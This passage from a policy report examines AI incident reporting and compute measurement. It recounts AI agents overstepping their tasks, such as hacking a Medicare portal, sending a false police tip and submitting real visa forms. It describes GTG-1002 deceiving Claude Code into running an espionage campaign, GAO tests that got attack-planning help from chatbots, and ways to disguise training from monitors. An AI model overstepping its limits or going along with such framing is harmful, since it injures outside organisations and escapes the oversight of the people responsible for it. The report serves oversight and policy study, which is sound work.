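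Ministers called the impact of the breach relatively minor, and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed with a suggestion at the inquiry that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. A more careful intruder, or one who did not plan to tell the victim, might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

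Shorter legal deadlines would remove only part of such a delay. If a law had required OpenAI to report the breach within 48 hours of discovery, as California may soon do for critical safety incidents, the email would have been due by 14 August, 57 days after the event. A deadline that runs from discovery also gives a company little reason to look for incidents. SB 53 doesn't define "discover", according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, so companies have to decide for themselves when its 15-day reporting period begins. LawAI therefore recommends a separate duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

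The case of the false police tip was similar. An Anthropic model submitted the tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and the company noticed in late September. The police were told in early October and complained of a delay of about two months, according to Hoefer. In the visa case, Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that instead. The State Department processed none of the 20 incomplete applications, and learned from Anthropic that a model had sent them.

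Anthropic disclosed three breaches by its Claude models in a single announcement. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that they happened during misconfigured tests going back to April, so the public may have waited more than three months to hear about the earliest.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack on it. The company announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had carried out the attack from start to finish, but it did not know whose agent it was. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI discovered four days later, on 20 July, that its agents were probably responsible. The agency in the hospital case is in much the same position as Hugging Face was during those four days, and it can't count on a developer coming forward.

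Finding such incidents in old records takes a lot of work. According to Information Age, OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of data with some 7,000 specialised chips, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and had informed over 100 organisations by early October. No government could do this search without the company's data. The number of known incidents also depends heavily on how hard each company looks, so a developer that reports many may just have looked harder than one that reports none.

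Companies also have reasons to say little. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. Hoefer observes that a candid report of what failed and what engineers knew at the time is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. GovAI therefore recommends trying out "safe harbour" arrangements, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and honestly.

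In September OpenAI introduced a framework for publishing such cases, with six initial reports. Cases that affect an outside organisation go on a "Slow Track", where the company intends to publish a first notice as soon as possible. The slower track gives the victim time to repair the flaw before other attackers hear of it, but it also means that cases with outside victims can take longest to reach the public. The Medicare breach was not among the first six reports.

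### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

These incidents all began with a company testing or running its own models. When people misuse a model on purpose, governments often learn of it through threat reports, which developers publish after they have found and closed the accounts of criminals, spies or propagandists. Each developer decides which cases to include, how much to say and when to publish. One of the most detailed reports is Anthropic's account of GTG-1002, its name for what it believes is a Chinese state-sponsored group.

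Anthropic's *Disrupting the First Reported AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that in mid-September 2025 the company noticed suspicious activity by a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was carrying out defensive tests. They also split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless individually.

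People chose the targets. Claude mapped the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. Once an operator had approved the next step, Claude used the code to break in, collected passwords, tried them on other systems, and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. It kept notes so that operators could resume the work. The group relied mostly on freely available security tools and wrote little malicious software of its own.

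Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down, sometimes claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a secret discovery.

Over about ten days, Anthropic banned accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It published a report on the activity on 13 November, roughly two months after first noticing it.

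Outsiders could check very little of this. Anthropic did not name the victims or publish the network addresses, file fingerprints and similar traces that other organisations could have used to search their own systems for the same intruders. It also did not release its evidence for blaming the Chinese state or explain how it had calculated the 80 to 90 per cent figure. Its announcement at first said that the attackers had made thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic later corrected to thousands of requests, often several per second. Nobody could confirm either statement without access to the logs.

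Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Victims may not want publicity, and details can help the next attacker. Authorities that worked with Anthropic may have seen more than the public did, but they were still looking at Anthropic's reconstruction of one group's activity on its own service. They could not tell from this how many similar groups Anthropic had missed, or how many were using another developer's model. SB 53 was not yet in force, and would probably not have required a report anyway, since the campaign caused no known deaths and no known damage on the scale of $1 billion.

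### Government tests and public databases

Concern about AI helping attackers has grown, and the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites several apparent attempts by individuals to create bioweapons with AI products. A government can test whether a model would help an attacker without waiting for its developer to do so. In spring 2026 investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They asked two of the models for help with a bombing and the other two for help with an attack on the electrical grid.

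All four platforms refused some requests or applied other safeguards, such as suspending accounts. But the investigators got usable information from each in under 12 hours, and combined it with outside sources and their own experience into plans that GAO considered largely viable. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that there were too few trials for statistical significance or for comparing the companies. Specialised bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute study models' capabilities in much more depth. Such tests can reveal a weakness before anyone exploits it, but they can't show whether anyone already has. GAO released its report publicly on 18 November, more than five months after the tests, and the companies may have changed their safeguards by then.

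The best-known public databases of AI incidents come from the Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Both draw mainly on media reports, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. They will therefore miss incidents that no journalist hears about, and would have missed the Medicare breach until the prime minister announced it. They will also contain few near misses, since these rarely make news. The Federation also says that the US government has no adequate means of its own to track harmful AI incidents.

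None of these sources provides a good denominator for the harms it records. OpenAI's review is a partial exception. The company said the review covered "billions" of agent evaluation and training runs, and by early October it had notified more than 100 organisations. The figures suggest that such incidents are very rare per run, but one run might affect several organisations, many runs might affect the same one, and the review was still going on. To compare developers or follow a trend, a government would need both numbers from every company, counted in the same way. The figures also cover only OpenAI's own runs, so they don't show how often its customers misuse its models.

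### Models that people run themselves

Open-weight models are even harder to track, because developers receive no logs from copies run on private hardware. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that the focus on the largest developers has neglected this risk. They consider a June demonstration at the University of Toronto more worrying than the Hugging Face attack. Researchers there showed that publicly available models running on local machines could drive a computer worm, a program that copies itself between devices, and that the worm could change its strategy as it spread.

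Matias and Zhang also report that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents by early 2026. Half of the downloaded agents were designed to operate in unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. Someone who combines such a tool with a downloaded model can run an agent without an account at any AI company.

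If the hospital attackers worked this way, no incident-reporting law would help the agency much. SB 53 and RAISE put the duty to report on the developer, which would not learn of the attack unless a victim or investigator told it. The attackers have the logs and can delete them. If they rented their chips, the compute provider has a record of the rental, but neither law requires it to report anything.

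## How is compute use measured, and what can a provider tell from it?

If the hospital attackers rented their chips, the provider's bill for that weekend might show eight Nvidia H100s for 48 hours. That is enough to charge the customer, but an hour on a new chip buys several times as much computation as an hour on an older one. To compare customers, or to apply a legal threshold, an authority needs the number of operations:

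operations = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × seconds of use

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform per second in theory. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chip reaches in practice. Chips always fall short of their peak because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other, or sit idle between jobs. Nvidia gives the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. Eight H100s running for 48 hours could perform at most 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations. The real number would be lower, but the bill doesn't show how much lower.

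Heim and colleagues call this a theoretical estimate, because it starts from the hardware a customer could have used. A provider can improve on it with measurements from the machines, such as how busy the chips were, how much data they moved or how much power they drew. One problem with these measurements is that power doesn't rise in proportion to the work done, so a provider would have to calibrate power readings for each type of chip. Even a perfect count of a customer's computation gives only an upper limit for any one job, since the customer may have run several.

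### Estimating compute from the model

Someone who knows how many parameters a model has can instead estimate compute from the number of tokens it processes. A language model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to process each token, so inference takes about two operations per parameter per token.

Training starts with the same calculation, known as the forward pass. A backward pass then works out how to change each parameter, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Together, the two passes take six operations per parameter for each token, so training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations in total.

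Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, counts only these active parameters when it estimates training compute. Counting all the parameters would overestimate the compute.

Researchers apply the inference rule in the same way. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports running 1.56 billion tokens through a 70-billion-parameter model, and calculates that this took 2.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, or about 140 billion per token. If the hospital attackers used a model of that size, their eight chips could have processed at most 10 billion tokens over the weekend, or about one billion at a tenth of peak speed. But a provider that only rents out chips can't do this calculation, because it doesn't know which model the customer ran.

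### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta published enough about its model Llama 3.1 405B for anyone to compare the two methods. The model dates from July 2024 and is no longer near the frontier, but few developers of large models have disclosed as much since.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a Meta model that has 405 billion parameters, uses all of them for every token, and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens of text. The rule gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.79 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and Meta's own figure is 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

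Meta's model card, reproduced in Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, lists a training time of 30.84 million H100 hours. (The card's total of 39.3 million hours includes two smaller models.) At peak speed, the chips could have performed 1.10 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in that time. Dividing the 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations used in training by this number gives a utilisation of about 35 per cent.

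Meta reported somewhat better performance during the run itself. Lockwood, in *Llama 3.1*, lists 380 to 430 trillion operations per second for each chip, or 38 to 43 per cent of the peak. The chip-hours may include time lost to crashes and restarts, or later work on the model, which would lower the average. The rule of six is also approximate. Nvidia's benchmarking guide for the same model uses a figure about 9 per cent higher, which would raise the implied utilisation to roughly 38 per cent.

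A provider with only the bill would have had to guess the utilisation, and any error in the guess carries straight through to the result:

| Assumed utilisation | Estimated training compute (operations) |
|---|---|
| 25% | 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 35% | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 50% | 5.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 100% | 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

How much this matters depends on how close the run is to a threshold. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations (Ansari 2026, *Beyond Training*). Llama would exceed that at any utilisation above 9 per cent. To reach the 10<sup>26</sup> in the withdrawn US order, it would have needed 91 per cent, far above what Meta achieved. A provider could therefore have placed the model between the two thresholds from the bill alone. A run with three times as many chip-hours would cross the US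 threshold at about 30 per cent utilisation, so a provider would need real measurements to tell which side it was on.

Assuming the wrong number format can cause a larger error. The H100's peak speed is twice as high for 8-bit numbers as for 16-bit ones. Meta used a 16-bit format, so a provider that assumed 8-bit and kept the utilisation at 35 per cent would have doubled its estimate.

Published estimates can be hard to reproduce for similar reasons. Heim and colleagues write that reaching 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days takes around 60,000 H100s at 34 per cent utilisation. With Nvidia's 16-bit peak speed for the H100, the formula gives about 38,000 chips. They may have assumed a lower peak speed. A compute report would be easier to check if it included the chip model, number format and utilisation along with the total.

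### How training differs from inference

A provider can't tell from the total compute used whether the customer was training a model or running one. Training Llama used as much compute as running the finished model on about 47 trillion tokens. To tell the two apart, a provider can use workload classification, which means inferring the kind of computation from technical signals without reading the customer's data.

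The simplest sign of a large training run is the number of linked chips. Meta trained Llama on more than 16,000 H100s, which would have taken about 80 days if all the chips ran throughout. Inference, which means using a trained model to answer requests, can be split among many separate copies of the model, each running on far fewer chips and exchanging little data with the others. In training, all the chips work on the same model and must repeatedly combine their results, so traffic between the machines is heavy and regular, while little data needs to go to or from the internet. Heim and colleagues also expect a large training run to keep its chips at a fairly constant level of activity. Activity during inference is more likely to rise and fall with demand.

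Training and inference also use memory differently. Training software stores intermediate results for the backward pass, and usually several extra numbers for each parameter, which it uses to calculate the next adjustment. Inference needs neither, but it keeps a cache of the text it has processed so far.

For the same number of tokens, training takes about three times as much energy as inference. But a provider usually doesn't know the number of tokens, so the pattern of power use over time is often more informative than the total. Each training step ends with an update to the parameters, which draws less power than the calculations before it. In a large run, thousands of chips can also pause together. In a passage quoted by Willison, Meta describes power use across a data centre jumping or dropping by tens of megawatts when this happens.

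These signals are clearest for the largest runs. Someone who fine-tunes a small model (adjusts a finished model with extra training) might use eight chips for an afternoon, and a provider could learn little from the number of chips and the duration.

### Classification experiments

The best-known data comes from the MIT Supercloud, a research computing cluster. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, ran 3,430 jobs and labelled each with the neural network involved, using 26 classes from ten families that included image recognition and language models. Seven sensor readings from each chip covered its activity, memory, temperature and power. Given one minute of readings from the middle of a job, the best of their simpler classifiers identified the right class 93 per cent of the time. With the first minute instead, the same method was right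 82 per cent of the time, perhaps because loading data produces similar readings whatever the network.

Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, raised the accuracy to over 95 per cent by summarising each job from start to finish. Heim and colleagues cite this result in support of workload classification. But all the labelled jobs were training runs, so the experiment showed that software can identify which network somebody is training but did not test whether it can distinguish training from inference.

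The 95 per cent figure may also be too high. Many jobs used several chips, and the 3,430 jobs produced 19,481 recordings. Weiss and colleagues appear to have split the recordings at random into training and test sets. If so, the classifier could have been trained on one chip's recording and tested on another's from the same job.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether an observer can tell that a chip is training a model at all, a question that matters more for reporting. They ran 162 workloads a total of 1,404 times on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop part to the B200 used in data centres. The workloads included training language models of up to 70 billion parameters, answering requests with finished models, mining cryptocurrency and running scientific simulations. Once a second, they recorded nine readings that the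 chips already provide, such as power, temperature, memory use and clock speed.

The classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time. It missed about 1 per cent of training and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of everything else as training. The false alarms could be a problem for a provider whose customers mostly do inference, because 10,000 half-minute samples of ordinary inference would produce about 300 of them. A provider could demand stronger evidence before flagging a customer, but would then miss more training.

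The classifier was also at least 99 per cent accurate on a type of chip left out of its training data, provided the data covered the other eight types. This is useful because a regulator could not collect fresh examples every time a new chip came out.

### Disguised training

Customers who want to avoid a reporting duty may try to disguise training as other work. Rahman and Tajdari invented 20 kinds of disguise over five rounds, improving the classifier after each round. Some slowed the chips down or imitated cryptocurrency mining, and others mixed short bursts of training with long stretches of inference.

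In the final round, the evader had a copy of the previous classifier and could train only while that copy rated training as unlikely. This evaded the existing classifier up to 94 per cent of the time. An improved version, trained on similar tricks, detected 43 to 87 per cent of final-round disguises that were not in its training data. The hardest disguise to detect combined long stretches of inference with LoRA, a method of fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added parameters.

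Training spread over several chips was much easier to detect, at 99.6 per cent or better, because the evader also had to disguise the traffic between chips. This is encouraging for detecting large training runs, although the tests used at most eight chips at a time and a frontier run uses many thousands.

All of this assumes the readings are genuine. A customer who rents part of a cloud computer usually can't change what the provider's own software reads from the chip, but a company that owns the machines could send false readings or replay old ones from a harmless job.

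In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power use of one Nvidia H200 from outside the chip, by clamping a probe around its power cable and taking ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 open-weight models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. A classifier then sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work, and was right 97 per cent of the time on models it had not been trained on.

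They then tested four disguises on 680 further recordings, testing each disguise with a classifier trained on the other three. The classifier detected at least 99 per cent of training for three of the disguises, but 48 to 88 per cent when LoRA was mixed with inference. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power during a parameter update raised the lower figures to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent compared with ordinary fine-tuning, so somebody hiding a large run would need more chips or more time.

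The experiment covered a single chip, and an inspector would need physical access to install such a probe. Every training recording also contained at least one complete parameter update. A single training step takes 12.8 seconds in Nvidia's example for Llama 3.1 405B, so a five-second recording of a run like that could miss the update. Longer recordings would probably solve this, but the accuracy might still not carry over to a cluster of thousands of chips.

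A more fundamental difficulty is that training and inference may become more alike. Ansari's companion paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), warns that classification depends on their signatures staying distinct. Reinforcement learning already combines the two. The model writes many answers, which is inference, and the training software then adjusts the model's parameters to favour the better ones. Neither 2026 experiment lists reinforcement learning among its ordinary training workloads, although developers now rely on it heavily.

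### What a provider can establish

In early 2024, Heim and colleagues assessed which facts a provider could check, using companies' privacy policies and interviews with six commercial providers. They judged that a provider could probably verify who its large customers are. The provider already has names, payment details and network addresses, but customers can fake many of these. For the few customers who use enough compute to train a frontier model, they suggest using the more thorough checks that banks make on high-risk clients, including finding out who ultimately owns the company.

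They rated estimating compute totals as feasible, and thought providers could probably recognise large training runs and large-scale inference. They were cautious about the 95 per cent result from MIT, because researchers had mostly generated the data themselves under fairly uniform conditions. Even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

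They therefore suggest combining several kinds of evidence. A provider would first list the hardware configurations it sells that are large enough for frontier training, and collect examples of different workloads on each. Customers using those configurations would declare their intended use. The provider would compare the declaration with the technical signals and follow up with the customer if the two did not match or if the classifier's result was uncertain. This seems more practical than relying on the classifier alone, because a customer with an innocent explanation can give it.

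Providers cannot determine facts that depend on a customer's code and data, such as whether the customer ran a particular safety test, because they generally promise not to look at either. Confidential computing, which uses protected hardware to prove selected facts about a job, might eventually let providers verify such facts without seeing the code or data.

Even if every provider measures compute correctly, a customer could split a training run between providers so that none of them sees the full amount. Heim and colleagues recommend recording the rate of use as well as the total, because a customer with enough chips to reach a threshold quickly would stand out even after using a provider only briefly.

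### Ansari's ratings for inference

A company that runs the model itself has much better information about inference. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (September 2026) uses documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon to rate 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference. Six are for monitoring.

| Mechanism | What it records | Rating | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage accounting | Tokens in each request and answer | Currently deployable | Covers only requests that pass through the provider |
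| Workload classification | Which parts of a mixture-of-experts model each request activates | Near-term | No provider in the study makes these logs available |
| Cache and reasoning accounting | Text the model reused from earlier processing, and tokens it spent reasoning before it answered | Currently deployable | Measures compute only indirectly |
| Location monitoring | Which region handled a request | Currently deployable | Doesn't prove where the chip was |
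| Identity and request tracing | Which account sent a request | Currently deployable | Falls short of full know-your-customer checks |
| Power and cost monitoring | Energy and cost of each request | Speculative | No provider in the study offers energy figures per request |

In the experiments above, workload classification mainly means separating training from everything else. Ansari instead wants to separate kinds of inference, such as writing code and recalling facts, by recording which parts of the model are active.

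The third mechanism corrects a weakness in the rule of two operations per parameter. When many requests begin with the same long document, a provider can store the intermediate results and reuse them. Multiplying all the tokens by the size of the model would then overstate the compute used. Leaving out reasoning tokens would understate it, since a short answer may follow thousands of tokens that the user never sees.

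"Currently deployable" means only that at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. The records could still be incomplete, impossible for an outsider to verify, or vulnerable to cheating. Providers built these systems mainly for billing, security and customer service, which don't require records that a regulator can rely on.

Ansari assesses cheating separately, across twelve combinations of three capability levels and four roles, such as developer and user. Usage accounting is adequate in three of these combinations, partly adequate in one, inadequate in two and not relevant to the other six. None of the 20 mechanisms is adequate against a state-level adversary that runs the service itself. The ratings don't apply to open-weight models on private hardware.

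The ratings also involve some judgement. A second person independently rated seven of the 20 mechanisms, agreeing on five and rating the other two more cautiously. Ansari's "speculative" rating for power monitoring applies to energy figures for individual requests, and one chip may handle many requests at once. The rating is therefore consistent with data centres already having power meters, and with the good results Gargiulo and Kulp got from a power cable.

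### Four kinds of provider

What a provider can see depends largely on how much of the system it runs. A bare-metal provider rents out whole computers, and the customer installs everything, including the operating system. A managed cloud service runs the underlying system, and customers run their own programs on it. A model host is a deployer that runs the model and lets customers send it requests. A firm using its own chips has no outside customer.

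The table combines the findings of Heim and colleagues and of Ansari with what follows from these arrangements.

| Information | Landlord of bare machines | Managed cloud service | Model host | Firm using its own chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is using the compute | The company that rents the machines | The account holder, and sometimes individual logins | The account behind each request, but perhaps not an app's end users | Its own staff and projects |
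| Chip-hours | Yes, from the bill | Yes, from the bill | Yes in total, but customers usually share chips | Yes, if it keeps records |
| How hard the chips worked | Roughly, from power and network traffic | Yes, if it collects chip readings | Yes | Yes |
| Training or inference | An informed guess for large jobs | Probably, for large jobs | Yes | Yes |
| Which model | No | Not without access to the customer's files | Yes | Yes |
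| Tokens processed | No | Usually not | Yes, for each request | Yes, if it logs them |
| Content of requests | No | Not without access to the customer's data | Yes, while it keeps logs | Yes, if it logs them |
| Who could check the figures | The customer | The customer | Customers, and any provider it rents chips from | Chip sellers and the electricity supplier, but only roughly |

Managed services can keep detailed technical records. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) describes an academic cluster whose operators log each chip's power use every second, along with the time, machine and job name. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) cites earlier studies in which monitoring data helped to group jobs that ran the same application. If the agency in the hospital case found one of the attackers' jobs, such records might help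 it look for similar ones elsewhere in the same cluster.

A model host would be even more useful, but the agency would have to ask before the host deletes its logs. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and approved customers can arrange for it not to retain their content. Google's standard retention period is 90 days.

A firm that owns its chips knows the most about how they are used and is the hardest to check. Researchers are looking for measurements that would work even if the owner had tampered with both the computer and the chip. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) found that the timing of calculations and memory access shifts when a chip is busy, which could expose undeclared work. An inspector would need other evidence to find out what that work was.

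One hour of computing can also appear in several firms' records. A model host may rent its chips from a cloud service, which may rent the machines from a landlord. If all three reported the same chip-hours, an authority that added up the reports would count the work three times. The reports would need to identify the machines or the contract so that the authority could match them. Matching them would also let the authority trace an account at the model host to the building where the chips ran.

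## Does the compute used to train a model show how dangerous it could be?

Suppose a developer accurately reports to the government that it trained a model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. An official still has to decide what that figure implies about how dangerous the model could be. The usual argument is that more training compute makes a model more capable in general, and a more capable model could do more serious harm, so the government has more reason to look at it closely.

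In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) use this argument to defend compute thresholds, but call training compute "only a very crude proxy for risk". Compute correlates with how accurately a model predicts, which correlates with what the model can do, which in turn correlates with risk. Each correlation is imperfect, and the errors can add up.

### From compute to capability

The evidence is strongest for the effect of compute on prediction errors. Developers measure these errors as "loss", which for a language model is roughly how badly it predicts the next word in text it has not seen before. Researchers have found scaling laws, formulas that relate loss to compute, the number of parameters and the amount of training data. These are power laws, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about the same proportion, provided the developer increases the parameters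 and data to match. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) reports that OpenAI fitted a scaling law to smaller models and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss very accurately.

Governments care more about what people can do with a model than about its loss, and these abilities improve less smoothly than loss does. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication. Scores jumped once training reached about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. On a few other tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones, although on some of these, even larger models did better again.

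Some researchers think the sudden jumps come mainly from how tests are marked. A model that gets four digits of a five-digit answer right scores zero if only exact answers count, so steady progress can look like a sudden jump. Pistillo and colleagues reply that exact success is often what matters. For example, attack code that almost works does not get an intruder into a hospital's network.

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) treats this unpredictability as a reason to distrust thresholds. It points out that none of the policies of the time explained why danger should begin at 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup> operations in particular. Pistillo and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that developers may overlook a new ability before they release a model, so somebody should examine the largest models with particular care.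 Hooker seems right that the numbers are somewhat arbitrary, but a government that expects surprises may still want to know who is training the largest models.

Hooker also shows that small models often beat much larger ones. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best score among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years.

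These comparisons are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they seem. Training compute depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 22 times as much text as a 176-billion-parameter model takes the same compute. The small models in Hooker's examples are also newer, so they benefited from better data and methods. Among models of the same period, compute may still be a good guide. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article from the time of GPT-4, argues that the leading language models had consistently been trained with the most compute.

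Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, provides some support for this. When a developer doesn't disclose a model's training compute, Epoch estimates it from the model's test scores, using models of similar efficiency for comparison. On models whose compute it already knew, these estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough to distinguish a very large training run from a medium-sized one, but not to determine whether a model near a threshold is above or below it. Epoch doesn't use the method for "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, which do a lot of extra computation before they answer, because their scores may relate differently to training compute.

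### From capability to harm

Heim and Koessler give two reasons why more capable models could do more harm. People can misuse them for more dangerous purposes, and organisations are likely to rely on them more, so a model's failure could have worse consequences. But a more capable model may also fail less often and be harder to trick. Heim and Koessler say there is no data to show which effect is larger.

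The danger also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well their targets can defend themselves. A model that can exploit a known flaw in hospital software is much less dangerous once hospitals have installed the fix. If defenders use the same model to find and repair flaws first, its release might make hospitals safer.

Safeguards further weaken the link between compute and danger. Hooker points out that two models can take the same compute to train even if only one has had safety training. A compute threshold treats them alike. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) therefore recommends against using compute to decide whether a developer may go ahead with something risky. Tests of what a model can do measure the danger more directly, though they are imperfect too.

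### Specialised biological models

Compute is an especially poor warning sign for some specialised models. According to Pistillo and colleagues, MegaSyn, the drug-design program, took less than six hours to find its toxic molecules. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was trained for only a few weeks on 16 of Google's AI chips. Epoch looked in 2025 for biology models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and found none.

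The withdrawn US order tried to address this with a threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general one. Hooker reports that the protein model xTrimoPGLM had already exceeded that threshold about sixfold without appearing much more dangerous than earlier models. A developer could have avoided the lower threshold by keeping biological data to less than half of the training data. Some models with biological abilities, such as Galactica, would not have counted as biological models.

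Lowering the threshold for every model would catch more dangerous models, but also many harmless ones. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts at least 324 models that were probably trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations as of May 2025. Heim and Koessler would leave specialised models to separate rules, which seems sensible. Those rules would need another way to identify dangerous models, because training compute is such a poor guide to how dangerous a specialised model is.

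### Falling compute needs

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute, for example by removing duplicates from the training data or improving a model's design. Pistillo and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halves every 8.4 months, though the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, at 4.5 to 14.3 months. For image classification, one estimate of the halving time is nine months and an older one is 16 months.

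This uncertainty makes a large difference to how long a fixed threshold stays useful. Suppose a law sets the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations and never changes it. If the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls by the same factor every year, a new model with that capability can drop below the threshold after:

years = log(compute needed today ÷ threshold) ÷ log(yearly factor)

The table uses a factor of three, close to the central estimate for language models, and a factor of six, near the fast end of the range.

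| Compute needed today | Need falls threefold a year | Need falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>25</sup>, a tenth of the threshold | Already below | Already below |
| 10<sup>26</sup>, equal to the threshold | Below almost at once, at a third of the threshold after one year | Below almost at once, at a sixth of the threshold after one year |
| 10<sup>27</sup>, ten times the threshold | Below after 25 months | Below after 15 months |

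A reporting threshold set at ten times the compute that a dangerous capability requires today misses models with that capability from the start. A threshold equal to today's requirement is hardly better, since the next developer can stay under it by using a slightly more efficient method. To get a year or two of notice, a government has to set the threshold well below today's requirement, and it will then also receive reports on many less capable models.

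Those months could still be valuable. Pistillo and colleagues hope that governments and the leading developers can use such a period to study a new capability and prepare defences before many others can build it. The leading developers may keep crossing the threshold if they use the compute they save to train more capable models, but the developers catching up with them would stop reporting.

Techniques applied after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, better prompting, and teaching the model to use tools, can shorten the period further. Heim and Koessler cite research in which such techniques improved models as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would have. A new technique equivalent to a tenfold increase could eliminate the whole 25 months in the table at once.

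Adding fine-tuning to the reported total would not help much. Fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as the main training run, although Heim and Koessler knew of a case at about 14 per cent. The share may be larger now that developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning. The EU counts fine-tuning, but Heim and Koessler would leave it out. Many firms fine-tune the same model many times, and if fine-tuning counted, they would have to measure and perhaps report each version.

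Distillation creates a larger gap. A developer has a large "teacher" model write examples and trains a smaller "student" on them. The student gains some of the teacher's abilities, but its own training may use far less compute than any threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists distillation among the ways to get around a threshold. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below the threshold might also match one above it by doing more computation for each answer.

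### How many models cross the thresholds

One argument for thresholds is that few organisations can afford the largest training runs. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10<sup>26</sup> operations would cost about $70 million in chip rental alone, on optimistic assumptions about prices. By mid-2025 Epoch had listed 33 models, from only about a dozen developers, that it believed had taken at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. It thought another 22 were probably below that level but could not rule them out.

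Epoch considered its estimates highly precise for only nine of the 33 models. For many of the others, the developer had published too little, so Epoch had to rely on test scores, reported costs or what it knew of the company's computing resources. A mandatory report would replace these estimates with the developer's own figure. That would improve what governments know, even if they could infer little from the figure about how dangerous a model could be.

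The number of models above each threshold will probably grow quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected the total compute available for AI and divided it among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. Epoch made a similar forecast from trends in investment, chip prices and the number of models released each year.

| Date | Source | Above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
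|---|---|---|---|
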